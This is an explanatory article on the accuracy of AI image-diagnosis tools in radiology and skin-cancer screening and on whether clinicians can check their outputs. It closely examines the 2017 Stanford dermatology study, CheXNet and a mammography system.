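# AI diagnostic tools in radiology and skin-cancer screening: how accurate they are and whether clinicians can check them

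## What these tools do and how their accuracy is measured

AI diagnostic tools for medical images are programs that take in a picture, such as a mammogram, a chest X-ray or a photograph of a mole, and estimate whether it shows disease. Most of those on sale are for radiology, the branch of medicine that interprets scans and X-rays. *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from the software company GigHz about a study by its founder, reports 1,430 authorisations on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list of AI-enabled devices up to the end of 2025, of which 1,094 went through the radiology panel. The list records what companies may sell in the United States, but not how many hospitals use the tools or whether patients do better as a result.

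Companies and researchers usually describe a tool by its accuracy, often alongside the accuracy of specialists. The meaning of this figure depends on the tool's task, the patients in the test and how the researchers determined who had the disease. Every tool is sometimes wrong, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether a doctor using the tool could tell when.

### From picture to score

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point (or three per point in a colour photograph). An image classifier is a formula that turns those numbers into a rating. Current classifiers are mostly neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Weights, often millions of them, set how much each number counts at each step, and training is the search for good weights.

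Developers start with a collection of images labeled, for example, "melanoma" or "harmless". The network gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and a loss function measures how far that score is from the label. A common choice is −ln(*s*) for an image with disease and −ln(1−*s*) for one without, where *s* is the score. A melanoma that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. The training program calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each of the network's weights would reduce the loss, adjusts the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many times over the training images. The developers then fix the weights and test the network on images they had kept out of training.

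Training adjusts the network's weights to detect whatever patterns correlate with the label in the images, without anyone specifying what a tumour looks like. Those patterns might be signs of disease that a dermatologist would recognise, or they might be something else.

Developers first train a foundation model on a large and varied body of data and then adapt it to particular tasks, instead of training it for one task from the start. Aidoc (2026), which sells imaging software to hospitals, says that one such model underlies both a tool that sorts abdominal CT scans and one that drafts chest X-ray reports.

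Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) warn in their *ESR Essentials* guide for radiologists that a network's score is the patient's chance of having the disease only if the developers have calibrated the network. In a calibrated network, about 60 in every 100 images that score 0.6 show disease. To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the output counts as positive. An image that scores 0.6 is positive if the threshold is 0.5 but negative if it is 0.7. Hospitals cannot always change the threshold of a tool they have bought.

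### The roles a tool can have

The most limited tools only mark suspicious areas of an image. FDA guidance from 2022 distinguishes these detection aids from diagnostic aids, which also give an assessment, such as the probability that a lung nodule is malignant. With both kinds, the clinician can see the whole image and makes the decision.

Software that sorts cases by urgency changes the order in which radiologists read scans. If a head scan scores high for bleeding, the software alerts a radiologist, who can open that scan ahead of the others. The US regulation for this class of software, which FindLaw reproduces, describes a device that does not mark locations in the image or remove cases from the queue. Radiologists still read the low-scoring scans, but later. An error therefore delays the reading of a patient's scan, and that delay can be serious if the patient has a brain haemorrhage.

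Some uses of the software go further and replace a reader. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram in the United States, while double reading is standard elsewhere, with two radiologists reading each mammogram and an arbitration panel settling their disagreements. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) reviewed 13 studies with about a million screening examinations. In the most common arrangement, the software replaced one of the two radiologists, and a human specialist settled any disagreement between the software and the remaining radiologist. In a simpler arrangement without arbitration, women were recalled for further tests if either the radiologist or the software flagged their mammogram.

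How a screening programme uses the software determines how many people read each mammogram. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025) describes a workflow in which the software counts as the second reader whenever it agrees with the first. A second person reads the mammogram only when the two disagree, so if the radiologist and the software both pass it as normal, nobody else sees it. Other designs use the software's score to choose between one reader and two, as the Swedish MASAI trial did, or add the software to two human readings. In the GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), senior readers re-examined mammograms that the human readers had passed but the software had flagged.

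In autonomous use, the output decides the patient's next step and no clinician reviews the case. An early example is Oxipit's ChestLink, which obtained clearance in the European Union in 2022. It sends out reports on chest X-rays in which it detects no abnormality and passes the rest to a radiologist, according to The Verge's *First autonomous X-ray-analyzing AI is cleared in the EU*. Several of the mammography studies that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed simulated autonomous use on past examinations, and in these simulations 20% to 70% of examinations skipped human reading.

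The word "triage" covers several of these roles, so it doesn't reliably indicate what a product does. In the US regulation, it means reordering a queue without removing any cases. In breast screening, it can mean that a mammogram is read by one person instead of two, or by no one.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the rest

Suppose 1,000 patients come for a test, 250 of them have the disease, and the tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

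| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Tool clears the patient | 25 | 675 | 700 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 250 of 1,000, or 25%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags, here 225 of 250. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears, here 675 of 750. Both are calculated down a column, while the predictive values are calculated across a row. The predictive values matter more to a patient who has received a result. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 225 of 300, or 75%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have it, 675 of 700, or about 96%.

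The reference standard is whatever the researchers accept as the true diagnosis, and it determines which patients count as having the disease. The FDA guidance lists a biopsy or laboratory test, follow-up imaging, a later medical examination, the output of another device, and the judgement of clinicians who review the images. Some of these are much more reliable than others. Doctors rarely take a biopsy from someone who seems healthy, so for people with a negative result researchers mostly depend on follow-up, and a short follow-up misses disease that develops slowly. If the standard is the opinion of a panel of radiologists, the tool's measured accuracy is its agreement with that panel, so no result could show that the tool is better than the panel. The FDA also advises that the clinicians who decide the true diagnosis should not be the ones whose performance the study measures.

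Measured accuracy also depends on which patients are chosen for each column. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026) estimated sensitivity for lung cancer using 1,282 patients with confirmed cancers that were visible on the X-ray. This standard is clear, but the resulting figure leaves out every cancer the X-ray did not show.

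The threshold sorts patients into the two rows, and moving it reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In a Danish study, Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with software on 257,671 examinations. Their study, one of the 13 in the review by Sossavi and colleagues, tested two thresholds near the top of a scale that ends at 10. At 9.57, the programme would have found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 examinations and recalled 3.36% of the women. At 9.71, it would have found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%. Raising the threshold by 0.14 points would have meant roughly 100 fewer cancers found and 1,700 fewer recalls. Because such a small change can have this much effect, a fair test fixes the threshold in advance. In one of the 13 studies, the researchers tuned it on the same test set whose results they reported, which overstates the tool's accuracy.

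To compare systems without choosing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC). They plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people whom the tool flags) for every possible threshold and measure the area beneath the curve. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.9 means that the patient with the disease scores higher in nine out of ten such pairs. However, a clinic has to use a particular threshold, and Klontzas and colleagues caution that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning.

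### The same tool at 25% and at 1%

Suppose the same tool from the table is used in a clinic where only 1% of patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 10 have it, and the tool flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 990 patients without it, which is 99 people. Of the 108 people flagged, 9 have the disease, or about one in twelve, compared with three in four at 25% prevalence. Sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both cases.

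In general,

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where PPV is the positive predictive value. When disease is rare, the second term of the denominator swamps the first. The formula assumes that the two clinics differ in nothing but prevalence. In practice sensitivity can shift too, because a hospital that sees advanced tumours gives the tool an easier job than a screening programme that looks for small ones.

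A prevalence of 1% is realistic. The lung-cancer researchers assumed it for chest X-rays from general referrals, and Sossavi and colleagues put the prevalence of cancer in European breast screening, where women attend every two years, at about 0.5%. By contrast, Klontzas and colleagues note that roughly half the cases in studies that companies submit to regulators have the disease, mainly because a realistic mix would require enormous samples. They give the example of an authorised tool that looks for unsuspected clots in the lung arteries, with a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If half the test cases had such a clot, about 95 of every 100 flags would be right, but at a hospital where 3% of patients have one, 63% of the flags are false alarms. The tool's overall accuracy at that hospital is still 95%, which is lower than the 97% that a program would reach by never flagging anyone.

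Low prevalence also makes disease rarer among the patients the tool clears. In the 25% clinic, one cleared patient in 28 has the disease, compared with one in 892 in the 1% clinic. That is reassuring for patients, but it makes the tool's misses harder for a doctor to catch, because she would have to review hundreds of correct results to find one wrong one.

### What clinical oversight requires

Clinical oversight is a clinician's ability to notice a wrong output and correct it before it harms the patient. Some definitions are broader. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also includes monitoring a system's results over weeks and having it retrained when they drift, which may protect future patients. For the current patient, Gaube and colleagues write that error detection depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the person in charge can detect it, and whether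 the available intervention works.

To check an AI output, a clinician needs information independent of it, such as the image itself, earlier images, the patient's history or an examination. Without this, she can't tell a wrong output from a right one. She also needs time to use that information, but these tools are usually bought to save work, and a check as thorough as an unaided reading saves none. Her attention is limited too. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, observe that a normal person's mind will wander in a sufficiently dull supervisory job.

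The third requirement is skill. The European Society of Radiology recommends in *Guiding AI in radiology* (2025) that the person overseeing the software be trained in the task it performs. A radiologist who checks a mammography tool meets that standard. Family doctors who use a skin-lesion tool because they cannot reliably tell a melanoma from a harmless mole stand to gain the most from it, but they are much less able to check its results.

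Finally, the clinician needs the authority to overrule the output and have that decision take effect. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power and contrast it with "pseudo-options", where a person seems able to intervene but makes no real difference. *Beyond Automation* (2026) warns that a process can remain "substantively machine-led" even if a doctor signs off at the end. A doctor with real authority can also overturn correct outputs, so whether the check improves on an accurate system depends on how many right and wrong outputs the doctor overturns.

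These roles differ in how much human checking they leave in place. When software marks areas on a mammogram, the radiologist still sees the whole image and can in principle find a tumour the software left unmarked. When software sorts images by urgency, a radiologist still reads each one in full, but reads those ranked less urgent later. When software replaces the second reader, a radiologist still examines every mammogram, but there is no second radiologist who might catch her mistakes. When software works autonomously, nobody can notice an error in a cleared case until the patient returns with symptoms or a later audit finds it.

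### Which study can answer which question

A study's design can affect how AI tools compare with radiologists. *ESR Essentials* (2025), the European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, cites a review of 16 studies of AI systems that read mammograms. The systems clearly outperformed radiologists in reader studies, where clinicians interpret a fixed set of stored images, with a pooled AUC of 0.87 versus 0.81. In consecutive screening cohorts, the systems performed similarly to the radiologists who had originally read the images.

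Some studies test whether a system classifies stored images as well as doctors who see the same images. The 2017 Stanford skin-cancer study is a well-known early example. Researchers also test systems on patients from other hospitals and on deliberately altered images to see whether they remain accurate when conditions change. To learn whether doctors notice a system's errors, researchers mix wrong AI advice with correct advice and count how often doctors correct the errors. Trials and observational studies in routine care measure whether a clinic finds more disease, or causes fewer needless recalls, with the tool than without it. Where a system clears patients with no doctor involved, the key measure is how many people with the disease it clears, which researchers can learn only by following up those patients.

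## The 2017 Stanford skin-cancer study

In January 2017, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford University published *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* in *Nature*. They tested one neural network and more than twenty dermatologists on stored pictures of skin lesions, and reported that the network separated cancers from harmless growths about as well as the doctors did. The dermatology review *What is AI?* calls the study a landmark. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist on the team, told The Daily Beast that after seeing how well algorithms sorted dogs by breed, he wondered what they could do for skin cancer.

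Skin cancer suits this kind of test because dermatologists first diagnose it by eye. They look at the lesion, sometimes through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope, and decide whether to take a biopsy. Melanoma is the cancer they least want to miss. According to figures Esteva and colleagues cite, it makes up fewer than 5% of skin cancers in the United States but causes about three-quarters of skin-cancer deaths. Five-year survival is over 99% when doctors find it at the earliest stage and about 14% when they find it at the latest stage.

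### Building the network

The team started from Inception v3, a convolutional neural network designed by Google. Such networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Inception v3 had already been trained on about 1.28 million everyday photographs in 1,000 categories from the ImageNet computer-vision competition, so it already responded to edges, colours and textures, which also matter in pictures of skin. The researchers removed the final layer, which sorted images into those categories, and retrained the network on skin images, adjusting the weights in every layer. This procedure, called transfer learning, needs far fewer specialised images than training from random weights.

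Esteva and colleagues used 129,450 skin images covering 2,032 diseases, roughly a hundred times more images than earlier studies had used. The images came from 18 online collections and Stanford's hospital, and only 3,374 were dermoscopy images. The researchers set aside 1,942 images with biopsy results for the final tests. Many of the training labels were less certain, because the dermatologists who annotated the online collections did not always have a biopsy result. The network learned from pixels and disease labels alone, while many earlier programs relied on features that their developers had specified by hand.

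During training, a program resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels. It also rotated each image by a random angle, cropped it and flipped it half the time. Rotating and flipping the images gave the network more varied examples, and the labels stayed correct because a mole's diagnosis doesn't depend on its orientation.

Some lesions appeared in several photographs. If one photograph of a mole is in the training data and another is in the test data, a network can do well by recognising that mole. To prevent this, the researchers used file data and visual similarity to link images that seemed to show the same lesion or person, and kept each linked group entirely in either the training set or the validation set. They also report that no lesion in the final test sets appeared in the training data.

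Many of the 2,032 diseases had too few images to form a training class of their own. Dermatologists had arranged the diseases in a tree with three main branches: benign lesions, malignant lesions, and conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation. A program worked down the tree from the top. It made any branch with fewer than 1,000 images a single training class, and divided larger branches into their smaller branches, where it applied the same rule. This produced 757 classes, including amelanotic melanoma, a form with little or no pigment.

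For each picture, the network divides a total probability of 1 among the 757 classes. The probability of a broader category is the sum over the training classes beneath it in the tree:

P(*u*) = Σ P(*v*),

where *u* is the category and *v* runs over its training classes. In the paper's worked example, seven benign classes have probabilities of 0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, so the probability that the lesion is benign is 0.6. The same addition gives a high score for melanoma when the network divides most of the probability among several types of melanoma without strongly favouring one.

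### Results on three and nine disease classes

Esteva and colleagues first tested the network on the 127,463 images outside the final test sets. They divided these into nine parts, trained on eight, tested on the ninth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. The network had to assign each image to one of the three main branches, which random guessing would get right 33% of the time. Its accuracy, averaged over the three branches, was 72.1%. Two dermatologists who classified 180 of the images scored 65.6% and 66.0%.

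In a harder version, the network chose among nine groups of diseases, each containing conditions that doctors treat similarly. On average, it classified 55.4% of the images in each group correctly, compared with 53.3% and 55.0% for the same two dermatologists. Training on the finer disease classes helped, as a network trained directly on the nine groups scored only 48.9%.

These figures, which people quote less often than the biopsy results, are weak evidence for comparing the network with doctors. With 180 images, each dermatologist's score has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, which is larger than any gap between the network and the doctors. The labels used as the reference standard are also doubtful. Dermatologists supplied them, often without a biopsy, and two other dermatologists agreed with them only about two-thirds of the time on the three-way task. Some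 labels may have been wrong, or the photographs may not have contained enough information for a diagnosis. Esteva and colleagues call this measure inconclusive and use it only to show that the network was learning something relevant.

In the nine-way test, which covered the whole range of skin disease, the network often confused melanomas with benign moles. So did the dermatologists, who more often erred towards calling a lesion malignant. Both also had trouble with malignant tumours in the deeper layer of the skin, which can look like little more than a lump under the surface.

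### The three tests against dermatologists

For the main comparison, the researchers used only lesions with a biopsy result and tested whether the network could distinguish cancers from benign lesions of the same broad type. One test covered epidermal lesions, which arise in the outer layer of the skin. The network had to distinguish keratinocyte carcinomas, the most common skin cancers, from seborrheic keratoses, harmless growths. The other two tests covered melanocytic lesions, which arise from pigment cells, and the network had to distinguish melanomas from ordinary moles. One of these two tests used standard photographs and the other dermoscopy images.

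The dermatologists saw a sample of the available images, while the network was also scored on the full sets.

| Test | Images shown to dermatologists | Full test set | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma, photographs | 65 malignant, 70 benign (48% malignant) | 450 malignant, 257 benign (64% malignant) | 25 |
| Melanoma, photographs | 33 malignant, 97 benign (25% malignant) | 58 malignant, 167 benign (26% malignant) | 22 |
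| Melanoma, dermoscopy | 71 malignant, 40 benign (64% malignant) | 88 malignant, 922 benign (9% malignant) | 21 |

For each image, the researchers asked the dermatologists whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Dermatologists make this decision in the clinic, and it depends on more than the likely diagnosis. A doctor may think a mole is probably harmless and still want a biopsy, because an unnecessary biopsy does much less harm than a missed melanoma. *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers* reports that an experienced reader of dermoscopy images can reach a sensitivity of 90% with a specificity of 59%, which means flagging about four in ten benign lesions. Esteva and colleagues also asked the doctors whether each lesion was malignant or benign, and the results were similar.

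The network's AUC was above 0.91 in all three tests and changed by less than 0.03 on the larger sets. Each dermatologist gave one answer per image, so each appears on the graph as a single point, with one sensitivity and one specificity. Most of these points fell below the network's curve. For each of those doctors, there was a threshold at which the network would have done better on at least one measure and no worse on the other. A minority of the dermatologists did as well as the network or better.

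### Whether the network reached the level of a dermatologist

That graph favours the network in two ways. The curve includes every threshold, whereas a clinic must choose one in advance. The researchers also compared the network with the dermatologists' average, which understates the doctors' skill. Suppose one cautious dermatologist has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and a less cautious colleague has 65% and 95%. Their average is 80% and 77.5%. The two may be equally skilled and differ only in how readily they order a biopsy, in which case both points lie on the same curve. Because that curve bows outward, their average falls inside it, and a network with the same skill would seem to beat them. Averaging does not explain why most of the individual dermatologists' points also fell below the network's curve.

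The network also had information that would not come with a photograph. The images were "known to be either melanocytic or epidermal", so Esteva and colleagues used only the training classes from the relevant part of the tree. Suppose the network gives a dark lesion a probability of 0.2 for melanoma, 0.2 for a mole and 0.6 for seborrheic keratosis. Over the whole tree, the most likely answer is a harmless keratosis. If the lesion is known to be melanocytic, the program compares only melanoma and mole, which are equally likely. In a clinic, someone would first have to decide whether the lesion was melanocytic, and other pigmented lesions can look like melanoma. A photograph may also show a disease that was missing from the training data. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models*, later algorithms classified 6% of such images correctly, compared with 26% for experts.

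The mix of cases in the dermoscopy test is hard to explain. Esteva and colleagues report that they randomly selected 140 images from each full set, and that a dermatologist who did not know the diagnoses then removed images with too little resolution. A random draw of 140 from the full dermoscopy set would contain about 12 malignant lesions, but the comparison set had 71. The resolution check removed only 29 images, so it can't account for the difference, and they give no other reason.

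The high proportion of melanomas in the comparison set affects how likely a flagged lesion is to be malignant. With a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, about 94% of flagged lesions would be malignant in the comparison set, but only about 46% in the full set. The high proportion does not by itself inflate the network's AUC, which doesn't depend on the proportion of cancers, and the network did about as well on the full set. It may also have affected the doctors, who never saw the full set, because dermatologists used to seeing mostly harmless moles may judge too leniently when nearly two in three lesions are melanomas.

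Even the full set differed from what an ordinary clinic sees, because every lesion in it was suspicious enough to biopsy. It excluded the many moles that a dermatologist would dismiss at a glance and any melanomas that nobody had recognised. The researchers had also removed blurry and distant photographs from it. One source of the test images, a library in Edinburgh, consists mainly of pictures of white patients, according to *Assessment of deep neural networks*.

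The doctors in the study had only a picture, whereas a dermatologist in a clinic can also ask whether a mole has changed, feel it, and compare it with the patient's other moles. Such information had a modest effect in a later experiment by Haenssle and colleagues, summarised in *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*. When 58 dermatologists received clinical information and further images as well as the dermoscopy image, their specificity rose from 71.3% to 75.7%. Their sensitivity rose from 86.6% to 88.9%, but that change could have been due to chance. Esteva and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists use context beyond the image, and they limited their claim to classifying images.

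How AI compares with doctors also depends on the doctors' experience. The dermatologists in the 2017 study were all board-certified, but the paper does not compare junior with senior ones. ReachMD's *Limits of AI for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Real-World Settings* (2026) describes a recent comparison in which a modern foundation model matched physicians with three to ten years of experience, but dermatologists with more than ten years outperformed every model.

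### How much 33 melanomas can show

The photographic melanoma test covered the most serious cancer but had the fewest examples of it. It included only 33 melanomas, so each one changes the measured sensitivity by about three percentage points. For example, a hypothetical network that caught 31 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 94%.

The uncertainty around that figure follows from a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

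[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1−*p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the measured sensitivity, *n* is the number of melanomas and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 31/33 and *n* = 33, the interval runs from about 80% to 98%. At the top of that range, the network would miss about 20 of every 1,000 melanomas. At the bottom it would miss about 200. A dermatologist might reasonably accept help from the first of these systems and refuse it from the second, and the test could not tell them apart.

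Comparing the network with a dermatologist is also uncertain. Suppose a dermatologist caught 28 of the 33 melanomas, and the network caught the same 28 and three more. The network would have caught 94% and the dermatologist 85%, but they would have disagreed on only three cancers. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and all three would favor the same one a quarter of the time. Testing 22 dermatologists instead of one shows better how much dermatologists vary, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty from the small number of cancers, because they all looked at the same 33 melanomas.

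Esteva and colleagues justify the size of their full test sets by the standards of the ImageNet competition, which had 50 to 100 images per class. The full sets meet that standard, with at least 58 melanomas in each, but the set the doctors saw had only 33. The standard is also a poor fit for medicine. Errors in one class hardly affect an ImageNet score, which averages over 1,000 classes, whereas sensitivity in the melanoma test depends entirely on one class. Small test sets were common in this field. The systematic review *Automated detection of nonmelanoma skin cancer using digital images* found one study that reported perfect accuracy on a test set of ten images.

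Other groups could not easily repeat the work with more cases. The Stanford paper's data statement restricts access to the training images but directs readers to two archives for the test images, one of them in Edinburgh. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* therefore somewhat overstates the problem when it says the results were impossible to reproduce because the Stanford team did not release its data or use a public benchmark.

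### Saliency maps and rulers

Esteva and colleagues made saliency maps to see which parts of an image affected the network's answer. A program calculates how strongly a slight change in each pixel would affect the network's loss, a measure of its error, and draws the most influential pixels darkest. The paper shows one map for each of the nine disease groups. The dark areas mostly coincide with the lesions, and the researchers concluded that the network ignored the background and healthy skin.

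Nine pictures are a small basis for that conclusion about a collection of nearly 130,000, and the maps could not rule out that something next to the lesion affected the score in other photographs. A saliency map also shows only which pixels influenced the score, not what pattern in them mattered or whether a doctor would accept that pattern as a sign of cancer.

In a 2017 interview with The Daily Beast, Novoa described a problem with rulers in the photographs. Dermatologists tend to measure lesions that worry them, so a ruler in a photograph often goes with cancer. According to the reporter, the algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. The ruler was therefore a shortcut, a feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training images without being a sign of the disease.

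The published version is in *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page reply to two letters in a dermatology journal. Narla and colleagues write that "in our work" they noticed that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant", and explain that images with rulers in their dataset were more often malignant. Alex (2023) reproduces the passage in *AI and the ruler*. Narla and colleagues do not name the network in the passage, but three of the five, Kuprel, Novoa and Justin Ko, had also worked on the 2017 paper, and The Daily Beast connects the ruler problem with the system trained on 129,000 images. The remark is therefore likely about the 2017 network or a close relative, but the passage does not establish which.

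Narla and colleagues give an observation without numbers. They do not report how many images contained a ruler, how much the score rose, or what happened when the ruler was removed. A controlled test would show a network the same lesions with and without the marking. According to an abstract on Physician's Weekly, researchers later did this for a different, commercial network by adding digital scale bars to images of 130 lesions.

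Without such a test, nobody can say how much rulers contributed to the 2017 accuracy figures. If rulers appeared in the same pattern in the test photographs as in the training photographs, the shortcut would have raised the network's measured accuracy. But every lesion in the test had been biopsied, so dermatologists may have measured many of the benign ones too, which would have made the ruler less useful as a clue.

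A doctor who receives only a score cannot tell whether a ruler in the image has raised it. She can still examine the lesion and disagree, if she is skilled enough to judge it without the network. The 2017 study did not test whether doctors can catch the network's errors, because no doctor saw its answers. There is some reason to doubt that they can, since the network and the dermatologists tended to confuse the same diseases when sorting lesions into nine disease groups. If they also fail on the same individual lesions, a dermatologist will miss many of the errors she is supposed to catch. The paper does not report how often both misjudged the same lesion.

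### What the study established and how others retold it

Esteva and colleagues showed that a single network, trained directly on images and labels, could separate biopsied skin cancers from certain benign lesions about as well as most of the dermatologists who judged the same pictures. This was a substantial advance on programs that used hand-specified features and small image collections. They did not claim to have tested the network in practice, and near the end of the paper they called for research in real clinics, across the full range of lesions doctors see there.

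Press coverage often dropped these conditions. In January 2017, Slashdot ran the headline *Deep Learning Algorithm Diagnoses Skin Cancer As Well As Seasoned Dermatologists*, although the text below it correctly described a decision about whether a lesion needed further attention. The headline suggests that the network could identify any patient's lesion. The study's closest test of that ability used nine disease groups, and the network scored 55.4%.

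"Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks" suggested that smartphones could bring low-cost diagnosis to people everywhere, and projected 6.3 billion smartphone subscriptions by 2021. The Hospitalist later recalled this as the paper's prediction. The suggestion encouraged a broader reading of the results than the test images support. Those images came from a hospital and curated image libraries, with the blurry ones removed, so the accuracy figures do not apply to pictures that people take of their own skin at home.

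Sceptics have overstated the ruler story in turn. In a post collected by Altmetric, Eric Topol called the ruler in the 2017 *Nature* paper "the classic medical neural net fake out". The paper never mentions rulers; the story comes from Novoa's interview and the 2018 reply. Alex also quotes a retelling in which saliency methods revealed that the network relied most on a ruler. Narla and colleagues reported only that the algorithm seemed more likely to classify images with rulers as malignant, and the saliency maps in the 2017 paper highlighted the lesions.

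## Later comparisons of AI and doctors on stored images

Researchers soon claimed expert-level accuracy on X-rays and mammograms as well as skin lesions, and their claims became stronger. In November 2017, ten months after the skin-cancer study, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their network detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". The team, also at Stanford, listed the skin-cancer network among algorithms that had surpassed medical professionals, although Esteva and colleagues had claimed only that it matched them.

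### CheXNet

CheXNet is a convolutional network with 121 layers. Like the skin-cancer network, it started from weights trained on ImageNet photographs. Rajpurkar and colleagues retrained it on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. A program had extracted the image labels from the radiologists' written reports.

For the comparison with doctors, four Stanford radiologists with 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience labeled 420 X-rays from patients whose images were not in the training data. Nobody had an independent diagnosis for these X-rays, such as a laboratory test. The researchers therefore scored each reader against the other readers, using a measure called F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. For two readers it comes to

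F1 = 2*b* / (*m* + *n*),

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of X-rays that each reader flags and *b* is the number that both flag. If two radiologists each flag 50 X-rays and agree on 20 of them, F1 is 40/100, or 0.40.

CheXNet's average score was 0.435. The four radiologists scored 0.383, 0.356, 0.365 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. One radiologist did slightly better than the network. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between CheXNet and the average radiologist was 0.005 to 0.084, which only just excludes zero.

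All of these scores are low, and they measure agreement. Each radiologist's score is the average of four comparisons, three with other radiologists and one with CheXNet. F1 is the same whichever of two readers is treated as correct, so we can also use the published scores to calculate how well the radiologists agreed with each other. Multiplying each radiologist's score by four and adding the results gives 6.18. This total counts CheXNet's four comparisons once, which add up to 1.74, and each of the six pairs of radiologists twice. The average for a pair of radiologists is therefore (6.18 − 1.74)/12, or about 0.37. On average, radiologists agreed somewhat more with CheXNet than with each other.

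That could happen even if CheXNet were no better at finding pneumonia. A network trained on the reports of many radiologists learns something like their average opinion, which is usually closer to each radiologist's opinion than those opinions are to one another. F1 also falls when readers differ only in caution. If one radiologist flags 40 X-rays and another flags the same 40 plus 60 more, their F1 is 0.57, even if they would rank the X-rays in the same order.

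Pneumonia is also hard to diagnose from an X-ray alone. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that a shadow on the lung is more likely to be called pneumonia if the patient has a fever and a cough, and neither the network nor the radiologists had that information. They also had only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. Measured against the labels that came with the collection, CheXNet's AUC for pneumonia was 0.768, its second-lowest among 14 conditions. This was a clear improvement on earlier networks (0.633 and 0.713), but it means that CheXNet gave an X-ray labeled as pneumonia a higher score than one without that label in only 77% of pairs.

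In Stanford's announcement, *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists*, Kubota (2017) mentioned little of this and wrote that the algorithm could diagnose pneumonia better than "expert radiologists working alone". The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the network's labels agreed with those of four radiologists slightly better than each radiologist's labels agreed, on average, with everyone else's.

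### Mammograms and closed code

Breast screening offers a better reference standard, because biopsies and later screening rounds show which women had cancer. McKinney and colleagues, many of them at Google, used such a standard in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (*Nature*, January 2020). On stored mammograms from Britain and the United States, their system missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than the radiologists who had originally read the American mammograms and the first of the two readers of each British one.

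Other researchers could not repeat the work. Later that year, Haibe-Kains and colleagues objected in a *Nature* article, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that McKinney and colleagues had not released their code or described the training in enough detail. McKinney and colleagues had said that the code depended too heavily on internal tools to be released. In reply, they published more detail about their methods but still did not release the code. Part of the data, which was licensed from a hospital, also remained unavailable.

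The criticism meant that readers had to take the results on trust until someone tested the system on other mammograms, which outsiders could not do without access to it. It did not show that the results were wrong. CheXNet had the opposite strengths and weaknesses, because its images were public but the standard used to judge its answers was poor.

Systematic reviews from those years found similar weaknesses across the field. Liu and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The Lancet Digital Health* that deep-learning systems and health professionals were about equally accurate, but few of the studies they found had tested both on the same images from outside the training data. Nagendran and colleagues (2020) found few randomised trials in their *BMJ* review, and the summaries of many studies with a high risk of bias still claimed that AI matched or beat clinicians. Freeman and colleagues (2021),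 also in the *BMJ*, reviewed only breast screening and found that most systems in the large studies were less accurate than a single radiologist. The results that favoured AI came from small studies with weaker designs.

A newer review, *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, covers research from 2003 to 2025. It reports that even early neural networks performed as well as dermatologists on curated images. It assessed bias qualitatively, without scoring each study on QUADAS-2, the usual checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and it leaves a study-by-study table of bias to a future update. It therefore can't show whether study designs have improved since the earlier reviews. It also found no prospective data on whether patients live longer or do better when doctors use these tools.

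### A larger and harder test on skin lesions

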